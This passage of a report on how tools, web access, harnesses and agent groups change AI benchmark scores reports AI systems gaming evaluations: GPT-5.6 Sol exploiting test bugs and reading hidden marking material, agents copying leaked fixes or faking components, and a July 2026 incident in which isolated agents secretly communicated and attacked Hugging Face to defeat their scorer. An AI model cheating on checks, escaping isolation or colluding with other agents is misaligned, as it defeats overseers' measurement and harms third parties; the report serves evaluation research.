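All these comparisons were between agents that already had some tools. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of their scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools.

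### Web search on its own

To measure what web access alone contributes, an evaluator has to turn on search and change nothing else. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, did this with four models, in experiments whose latest results date from August 2026. The first 783 questions were about facts from before the end of the models' training data. Each model answered them with search off and then with search on, when it could choose to search up to twice.

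Another 288 questions concerned facts that had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. Kale compared the models' built-in search tools to a separate system that used Google. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, Google system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
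| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

On the older facts, search mostly made up for gaps in memory. The two smaller models had more gaps, so they gained about 33 points, while the larger ones gained about 14 or 15. With search, GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-mini shrank from 23 points to 6. On a test of this kind, a small model with search does nearly as well as a large model with search, and better than a large model without it.

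The compute-equivalent gain does not exist for questions about the changed facts, because the models could not have learned the answers in training. Even with search, they got only 61% to 71% right. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly chosen search queries and sources, rather than to mistakes in using what the models found. The Google system raised the same models' scores by 19 to 25 points. The choice of search system alone can therefore matter as much as most of the scaffold changes Starace measured, so "with web access" can describe very different test conditions.

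Search also made the models overconfident. Kale asked each model how sure it was of its answer, and its stated confidence was a worse guide to accuracy when search was available. The percentage of correct answers does not measure this, though it matters to anyone relying on the answers.

### Running code and managing context

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares a system's efficiency with that of human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's new model 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on the same day in September. The gap had nothing to do with the web, and it may be the largest reported for a single model in 2026.

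The two harnesses differed in how they managed context, the text a model can still read after many steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so some of the record of a long game has to be left out. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can reuse its earlier work. Neither harness gave Astra web access or a tool for running code.

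The two headline scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, a gap of 36 points. Two settings lower, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

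OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the cause. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible and fits ARC Prize's later results for Astra.

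OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every provider, and now publishes results for both setups. A common interface prevents a company from scoring higher because of the software around its model, but it can still put models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage if the harness discards that reasoning.

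Comparing scores obtained under different conditions is badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, still far above Sol's score.

Running code can raise a model's score because programs can do calculation and search for it. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers could not run code.

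It is hard to say how many points the code adds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% for Tycho, a scaffold that can build and test a runnable simulation of each game at the model's request. But that score is for the public games, which anyone can study in advance. Tycho also keeps a continuous conversation for each game, so its result combines the effects of code and better context management.

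### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

When developers report a score "with tools", they have usually switched on several things at once. They often publish scores with and without tools for benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of human knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives one such pair. A Hacker News thread on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 lists another, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's own figures for a recent version of its V4 Pro model.

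| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of questions missed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |

These gains are smaller than those on Kale's older facts, where search recovered between half and two-thirds of what the models had missed. Kale chose questions that a simple search could answer, whereas many exam questions presumably need expert reasoning even after the model finds the right page.

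Tools brought the models closer together. DeepSeek's model was 16 points behind Mythos 5 without tools and less than 5 behind with them. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are best regarded as level. Mythos 5 scored higher without tools and Mythos Preview scored higher with them, but the gap with tools is only about five questions out of 2,500, and even the larger gap without tools could be due to chance.

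For Mythos Preview, "tools" meant web search, page fetching, running code and compaction, with a limit of 3 million tokens, so its 7.9-point gain cannot be credited to any one of these. DeepSeek does not say which tools its model had, which makes its 17.3-point gain even harder to interpret. Part of any such gain could also come from finding the exam's answers online, although Anthropic blocks known sources and marks answers taken from them as wrong.

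### When more tools lower the score

The formula for Heron and Wren assumed that search never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Let *h* be the share of a model's correct answers that a tool spoils. Then:

*s*(*M*, tool) = *k*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *k*)*f*

A tool lowers the score when *kh* is greater than (1 − *k*)*f*, where *k* is the share of questions the model answers correctly without the tool, *h* is the share of those answers the tool spoils, and *f* is the share of the remaining questions it recovers. If a model already answers 90% of the questions correctly and the tool recovers half of the rest, the score rises by 5 points, but spoiling 6% of the model's correct answers cancels that gain. A strong model on an easy test can therefore lose much more from a tool than it can gain.

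Added scaffolding can lower a weak model's score too. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 46% of Starace's easier questions with the plain loop and only 23% when it had to write a plan first. It couldn't look anything up until it had written the plan, and it was then instructed to follow it, so an early mistake may have been hard to undo. In METR's experiment, the same model did noticeably worse with two popular open-source scaffolds than with METR's own very simple one.

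More tool calls don't guarantee a higher score either. On Starace's harder questions, the plain loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 6.4 for the scaffold with a separate plan, yet four of the five models scored higher with the separate plan.

Some conditions lower a score by design. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. According to the thread on their *System Card*, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

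Adding a tool can lower a model's score, because models sometimes use tools when they would do better without them. The tool doesn't reduce what the system could do in principle, since the system could ignore it. Switching on every tool therefore may not show the most a system can do. To measure that maximum, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best score. They recommend using the scaffold that people will actually have when the aim is to predict ordinary performance.

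Taking the best of several scores introduces a small upward bias because scores vary partly by chance, which may also be the only reason for the gap GPT-5.5 showed on GAIA. The exam scores in *JFinBench* have this bias too. An evaluator can remove it by choosing the scaffold on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

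## How web access can make a score misleading

Most people use AI systems with web access, but some of the points it adds to a test score may come from things that would not help a user, such as finding the test's answers online or breaking the rules of the task. The web also changes from day to day, so nobody can run exactly the same connected test twice.

### Finding the answers online

Most benchmarks are public, and their answers often are too. A system that searches the web during a test can come across the answers on a site that hosts the benchmark, an exam-preparation page or a forum. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on six medical benchmarks. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect in full.

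Pages with both a question and its answer reliably helped the agent, but pages that only named the benchmark or gave a question's wording did not. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time when it opened a page containing the question and answer, and 90% of the time one turn later. Part of that jump arises because the study marked turns without an answer as wrong. The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, but only 3% in MedQA and 1% in MedXpertQA.

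A leaked answer raises the score only if the system would otherwise have got the question wrong. If *q* is the share of questions with leaked answers, and *k* is the share of those that the system would have answered correctly anyway, then:

points added by leaks ≤ *q*(1 − *k*)

Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% with search off and 99% with search on. If it would also have answered 97% of those 60 questions correctly without the leaks, the leaks added at most 1.8 points to its score.

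Wang and colleagues say that leaks inflated the Tongyi agent's score by up to 4 percentage points on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate may be too high. It matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where its searches returned no benchmark-related page (20.8%), but those questions may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. Search raised the score by about 9 points in all, so most of the gain probably didn't come from leaks.

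BrowseComp's 1,266 questions test web search, so evaluators can't block the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detector flagged answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Eleven of these were in the set-up where one agent delegated work to others. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent set-up, Anthropic flagged three more answers and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

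The effect can be much larger on programming benchmarks that use real bugs from public software, because each bug's fix is already public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran two such benchmarks for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, with the project's stored history removed and the web blocked except for downloads of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

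On the other benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions also changed the ranking. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists.

| Model and setting | Open (%) | Restricted (%) | Rank when open | Rank when restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 11 | 13 |
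| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 15 | 8 |

Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable, although its own model comes out worst.

An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all the tasks. Yet the restrictions lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* for another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked. The BrowseComp figure, eight out of 11, is also similar.

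A system that copies an answer from the web may also have been able to work it out. Success with the web blocked does not prove that ability, because the fixes were public before the models were trained and a model may have memorized them.

Government testers found much lower rates in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the test records of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agents had succeeded by finding solutions online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, the only models that did so were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest in the sample. These low rates are not much reassurance about current models, because models have improved a great deal since then and CAISI found that failed attempts at unintended solutions were already much more common than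 successful ones.

### Tests that nobody can repeat

An evaluator can rerun a sealed test years later on the same files. On the live web, pages disappear, search engines change their rankings and new articles come out. Kale ran the search experiments within six days in August 2026 to limit these changes, but acknowledges that nobody can repeat live searches exactly.

The right answers to some questions, such as who currently heads a company, also change. Kale published the questions as a dated snapshot, together with a program that updates the reference answers. That keeps the benchmark usable, but a 2027 score would be based on different facts and a different web from a 2026 score. If the 2027 score was higher, the model might have improved, or the answers might have become easier to find.

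Some of the drift in scores is probably upward, because leaked answers accumulate. Wang and colleagues found the strongest signs of contamination on older benchmarks, but newer ones had already begun to leak through research papers, data-hosting sites and forums. A model's connected score could therefore rise because somebody had posted the answers, without any change to the model's weights.

An agent's search engine also affects how many leaked answers it reaches. On the same 100 MedQA questions, Gemini reached leaked answers for 60 and Step Deep Research for only 9. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step Deep Research's search tool favours Chinese-language pages and so misses many English copies of the exam.

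### Passing by breaking the rules

Systems can break a test's rules without any web connection, though a connection gives them more opportunities. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026, the result changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR (2026) treated rule-breaking. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task disallowed. In some cases, the model got hold of hidden material about how its work would be marked. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

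METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is how long a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it does not mean how long the system can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success *p* falls as the human time *t* increases:

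*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve stays above one half throughout the data, so estimating *h* means extending the curve to tasks longer than any in the test.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
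|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but that gives too low a figure if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly, and too high a figure if some cheating went undetected. Leaving the attempts out avoids judging them, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

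METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant for someone who wants work done as instructed. Leaving the cheating out fits Harding and Sharadin's account of capability better, because an output that exploits a bug is not an attempt at the task. However, their warning about discarding too many outputs applies here. A safety evaluator should also care about the cheating, since getting around a check is an ability. But the 270-hour figure does not measure that ability, because METR chose and timed the tasks as programming work.

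### When looking something up is the job

Accountants and programmers look things up all the time, so a test that forbids it may underrate a system. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that access to information contaminates a score when it lets the system succeed without using the claimed capability. CAISI similarly asks whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates.

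Evaluators can apply both ideas by asking whether the way the system found its answer would also work on a new problem of the kind the score should predict. GLM 5.3 Flash's use of the Japanese statute database easily meets this test, because a new client's question will also depend on the statutes. Finding the exam's answer sheet would not have met it, since the sheet wouldn't help with that client's question.

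An agent asked to fix an old bug in a public program might copy the fix that the program's maintainers later published. This success should not count as evidence that the agent can fix new bugs, because they have no published fix to copy. Reading the programming language's documentation would help with both old and new bugs, so a success that relied on it should count.

Suppose a firm runs outdated software and wants an agent to keep it patched. Many of the software's bugs already have published fixes, and a good engineer would find and use them. Copying a fix is a useful skill in this job because the next problem will be another old bug. A run in which the agent copies a published fix can therefore be good evidence that it can do this job, but worthless as evidence that it can fix a bug no one has solved.

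The second case comes from medicine. Valyu Deep Research appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, rather than the general web. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when they tested it on a sample of MedQA, but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. An agent that finds the right paper is useful to a doctor who wants to know what published studies have found, and it would also work for other questions that somebody has studied. But PubMedQA is supposed to test whether a system can interpret a study's results. A researcher with unpublished data needs that ability because there is no paper for the agent to find, so Wang and colleagues are right to count retrieved answers as leakage when testing for it.

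CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example of an evaluator writing such a distinction into the rules. In one of CAISI's cyber tests, agents may now download the target program's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not look up published analyses of the weakness they are supposed to exploit.

The new-problem test is less suitable for judging danger. Someone who wants to cause harm may need only one answer, and the harm is the same whether or not the system could have worked it out without looking it up. An evaluator can reasonably exclude looked-up answers from a measure of skill and still count them when estimating what people could do with the system.

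### Blocked sites, stored copies and new questions

The simplest remedy is to block the sites that hold the answers, as Anthropic does for Humanity's Last Exam, but this stops only the leaks that somebody already knows about. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, it also had another model search the transcripts for leaked answers, and staff checked the cases it flagged. An improved detector later found three cases that the first had missed, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

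Evaluators can instead block everything except a short list of approved sites. CAISI is making its coding tests fully offline, and will let agents in cyber tests install software and reach a few approved sites. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model while the agent works. They also disable web tools that run outside the test machine, because the block doesn't cover them. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and the stricter set-up prevented all 32 from doing so.

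Restricting network access to prevent cheating also removes legitimate help, such as documentation. If a score then falls, part of the drop may come from losing that help rather than from preventing cheating.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found agents still tried to cheat without network access, but did so less when prompts named the forbidden sources. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one. The fakes passed on the agents' own machines but failed when the evaluators tested the agents' changes on a clean copy.

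Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions as a safeguard, because a certificate of fairness should not depend on whether the system under test follows them. That seems right for certification, but a clear rule is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort.

A stored copy of the web makes tests repeatable. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection, so that only the model or its reasoning differs. WebArena tests acting as well as reading, using self-hosted shopping, content-management and collaboration sites. Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of its tasks. A copy that predates the questions and their solutions cannot contain published answers to them, and Cole and colleagues' frozen web could meet this condition for later tasks. However, tests on a stored copy don't measure what a system would do with today's news, real accounts or real people.

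The other option is to leave the web on and change the questions. This is probably the best remedy for leaked answers when rating a connected system, because the system keeps the resources it would have in use. Jain prefers bugs from private projects for this reason. But it takes a lot of work to keep writing new questions, and each time an agent types part of a private question into a search engine, the question may become less private.

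Keeping questions private also gives limited protection. Angulo and colleagues list five kinds of contamination, and a private test prevents only one, the presence of the questions themselves in the training data. That data may still include the documents behind the questions, the outcomes of the events in them, or very similar problems. The model may also find the answers during the run. In *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on collaborative software projects, the access token given to agents also opened the private store of reference answers, and a few agents took the answers from it.

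A system may find answers in one run and not in the next, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record contamination with each score rather than once for each benchmark. They proposed a form for this, on which evaluators may enter "unknown". None of the 41 model reports and evaluation papers they audited addressed all five kinds of contamination. Even the basic test conditions can be hard to find out. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered this only by reading their transcripts.

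## Capabilities that only a group of connected systems has

A network can connect an AI system to other AI systems as well as to web pages, so an evaluator has to decide what to rate. The evaluator can test each agent alone, treat the other agents as affordances and count what an agent can do with their help towards its reachable capability, or test the whole group as a unit. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) treats the way agents are connected as a source of risk separate from the components of any one agent.

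Testing agents one at a time takes the fewest resources, and it would be enough if an evaluator could infer what a group can do from its members' ratings.

### Two safe agents can make an unsafe pair

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows that connected systems can have a harmful capability that none of them has alone. Suppose a company runs two agents. One can read the customer file but cannot send anything outside the company. The other can email anyone but cannot open the file. Neither agent can leak the file alone, but together they can if they are able to pass messages to each other.

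Spera's framework describes such cases with rules, each of which lists the capabilities that together make another one available. Let *a* be reading the file, *b* sending email outside the company, and *c* leaking the file. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together yield *c*. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything one gets by starting with that set and applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then:

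cl({*a*}) ∪ cl({*b*}) = {*a*} ∪ {*b*} = {*a*, *b*}

cl({*a*} ∪ {*b*}) = cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}

The first line is what an evaluator gets by testing the agents separately and combining the results, and the second is what the pair can do together. If *c* is forbidden, each agent passes its own test, but the pair is unsafe. The two lines differ only because the rule needs two inputs. If every rule needed just one, anything the pair could reach could also be reached by one of the agents alone.

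Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. The paper's contribution is applying it to AI agents. It also estimates how often rules with several inputs occur in practice. In 900 records of tasks using several software tools, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more earlier results together. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often separate agents hold the pieces of something dangerous. It also rests largely on an automated labelling rule that Spera has yet to check on other datasets.

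The theorem proves only that unsafe pairs of safe agents can exist. Applying it to real agents requires some strong assumptions. One is that capabilities are all or nothing, and that systems never lose them or use them up. Another is that every member's capabilities are available to the whole group, so no agent refuses, misunderstands a message or forgets to mention something. Applying the theorem also requires knowing the rules. A computer can quickly work out a closure from a complete list of them, but nobody has such a list for language-model agents.

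If adding an agent never takes a capability away, then whenever a whole pool of agents is safe, every smaller group within it is safe too. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a single test of all hundred would cover them all. But real agents interfere with each other, so a large group may fail at something that two of its members could do.

The framework also implies that adding a copy of an agent adds nothing, because if both agents have only *a*, their pooled set is still {*a*}. This is reasonable for a skill or a password, but it leaves out the advantage of having more workers.

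### When joining agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a controlled comparison from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. A centralized group had a coordinator, a decentralized group debated, and a hybrid group did some of both. All used the same prompts and tools, and the agents in a group together had the same maximum number of steps as the single agent.

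The table gives average success rates for the single agents and for the best kind of group on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best group (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst tasks) | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4 | 35.0 | +1.7% |
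| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2 | 51.1 | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 | −39.1% |

Across all the groups and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The large gain on financial tasks came from work that divides easily. One agent could read the regulatory news, another the company filings, and a third could look at operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting it. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages. The independent groups did worst, with a 70% drop.

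Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though the best groups on WorkBench improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. Their full statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in performance on configurations it had not seen. The two programming and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small differences there mean little.

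These experiments do not show that a group can do something none of its members can. On the financial tasks, single agents succeeded about a third of the time, so the groups may have just succeeded more often at the same kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* attributes many of the gains from groups to the extra tokens they use. It cites a research system built by Anthropic in which a team beat a single agent by 90.2% but used 3.75 times as many tokens. For a safety rating, the extra token use may be part of the danger. But the gain isn't evidence that cooperation itself helped, because one agent given as many tokens might have done as well.

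Newer models seem to cooperate better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each told to search a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The connected agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of those flaws were outside the areas the separate agents had been told to search. In the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Both searches found 12 of the same flaws, so the group missed nine that the separate agents found.

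Agents did worse when their work was interdependent. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and the games were bad regardless of the model used. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote code that conflicted with other agents' code and then abandoned much of it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their work accepted.

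Another of Anthropic's experiments comes close to testing Spera's assumption that agents pool everything they have. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. In Spera's terms, the groups on the other models held both *a* and *b* but usually failed to produce *c*. A theorem that assumes perfect sharing will therefore overstate what most groups can do, though by much less for the strongest model.

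### General intelligence spread over many systems

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, none of which is general by itself. The paper uses AGI to mean a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Most safety researchers expect it to arrive as a single system built by one developer.

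One argument starts from the unevenness of current models, which can solve very hard problems and still make silly mistakes on easy ones. The most capable models are also too expensive for most jobs, so firms will buy cheaper specialists with different skills and tools. Shared communication standards then let agents find each other and pass on the parts of a job they cannot do to agents that can. A better way of assigning the work might suddenly make the whole network much more capable, even though no model in it had changed.

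This would be a serious problem for ratings. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that every agent in such a network could pass its own audit while nobody measured what the network could do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups routinely solve but no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork becomes general.

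One objection, which they raise themselves, is that people would probably be part of the network. A group of agents that can hire a human expert for anything it finds hard is general in a trivial sense, because the human supplies whatever is missing. They answer that the group would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, coordinated the work and gave people only narrow jobs. This distinction seems reasonable but would be difficult to apply to a real network, where people and agents may both give instructions.

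Their main example is also weaker than it looks. One agent plans a financial report, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the calculations. Tomašev and colleagues say that no single agent can do the whole analysis, but that may be only because each has different tools. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents with all the tools completed about a third of the financial tasks. The group has a capability its members lack in the same way as the two agents with the customer file, where one agent with both kinds of access could do the same thing.

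Progress in single models may also make the patchwork unnecessary. The December 2025 paper notes that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By June 2026, METR's rough estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. If single models keep improving at this rate, one could become general before any network does. A network of specialists might still be cheaper, but its advantage would then be price rather than abilities that no single system had.

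Poor coordination is another obstacle. In the mathematical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), crude agents can sustain a simple division of labour, such as a coder and a reviewer, but not a whole organization. Anthropic's results for older models are consistent with this, while those for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that coordination may be improving.

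Groups can plausibly do particular jobs that none of their members can do as currently equipped. The claim that a group could have general intelligence that its members lack is much stronger, and there is little direct evidence for it so far. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future network rather than today's.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents working together without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software using a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.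 About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could trick it. One agent found working login details and, the next day, a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent later ran its own code there. Hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours of the first breakthrough.

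The agents also organized themselves. One agent that had nearly used up its budget gave its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only benefit the others. A lone agent could not have run such experiments, because no other agent would have been left to use the results.

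About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal OpenAI model. They differed in their situations, including their tasks, their remaining budgets and what they had happened to find, rather than in their specialties. Spera's framework can describe the sharing of login details, but not the benefit of having hundreds of copies search at once.

A simple calculation shows how large that benefit could be. Suppose an attack has *k* steps, and each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of completing any one step. If the agents cannot communicate, one agent has to complete every step by itself. If they can, any agent's success lets all the others move on to the next step. The chances that the attack succeeds are:

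Without communication: 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

With communication: (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

If an attack has two steps and each agent has a 0.5% chance of completing each one, a group of 700 agents succeeds 1.7% of the time without communication and 94% of the time with it. A single agent would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts, so an evaluator who tested it ten times would almost certainly see it fail every time.

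These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the group's advantage, because copies of one model tend to think of the same things. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. If all 700 agents always made the same attempt, the group would do no better than one agent. The real advantage lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has measured it for the agents in this incident.

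METR judged that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it did not compare the group with a single agent, and it says the difficulty of some milestones is hard to know without further experiments. One agent took the first steps into Hugging Face, which suggests that individual ability mattered a good deal, although that agent seems to have been working on an assignment from another.

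Communication spread a false belief among the agents as well as useful discoveries, and the group wasted much of its effort as a result. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, no such check existed, and any agent could have submitted an answer and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check, and by 13 July they had found no general way to do it.

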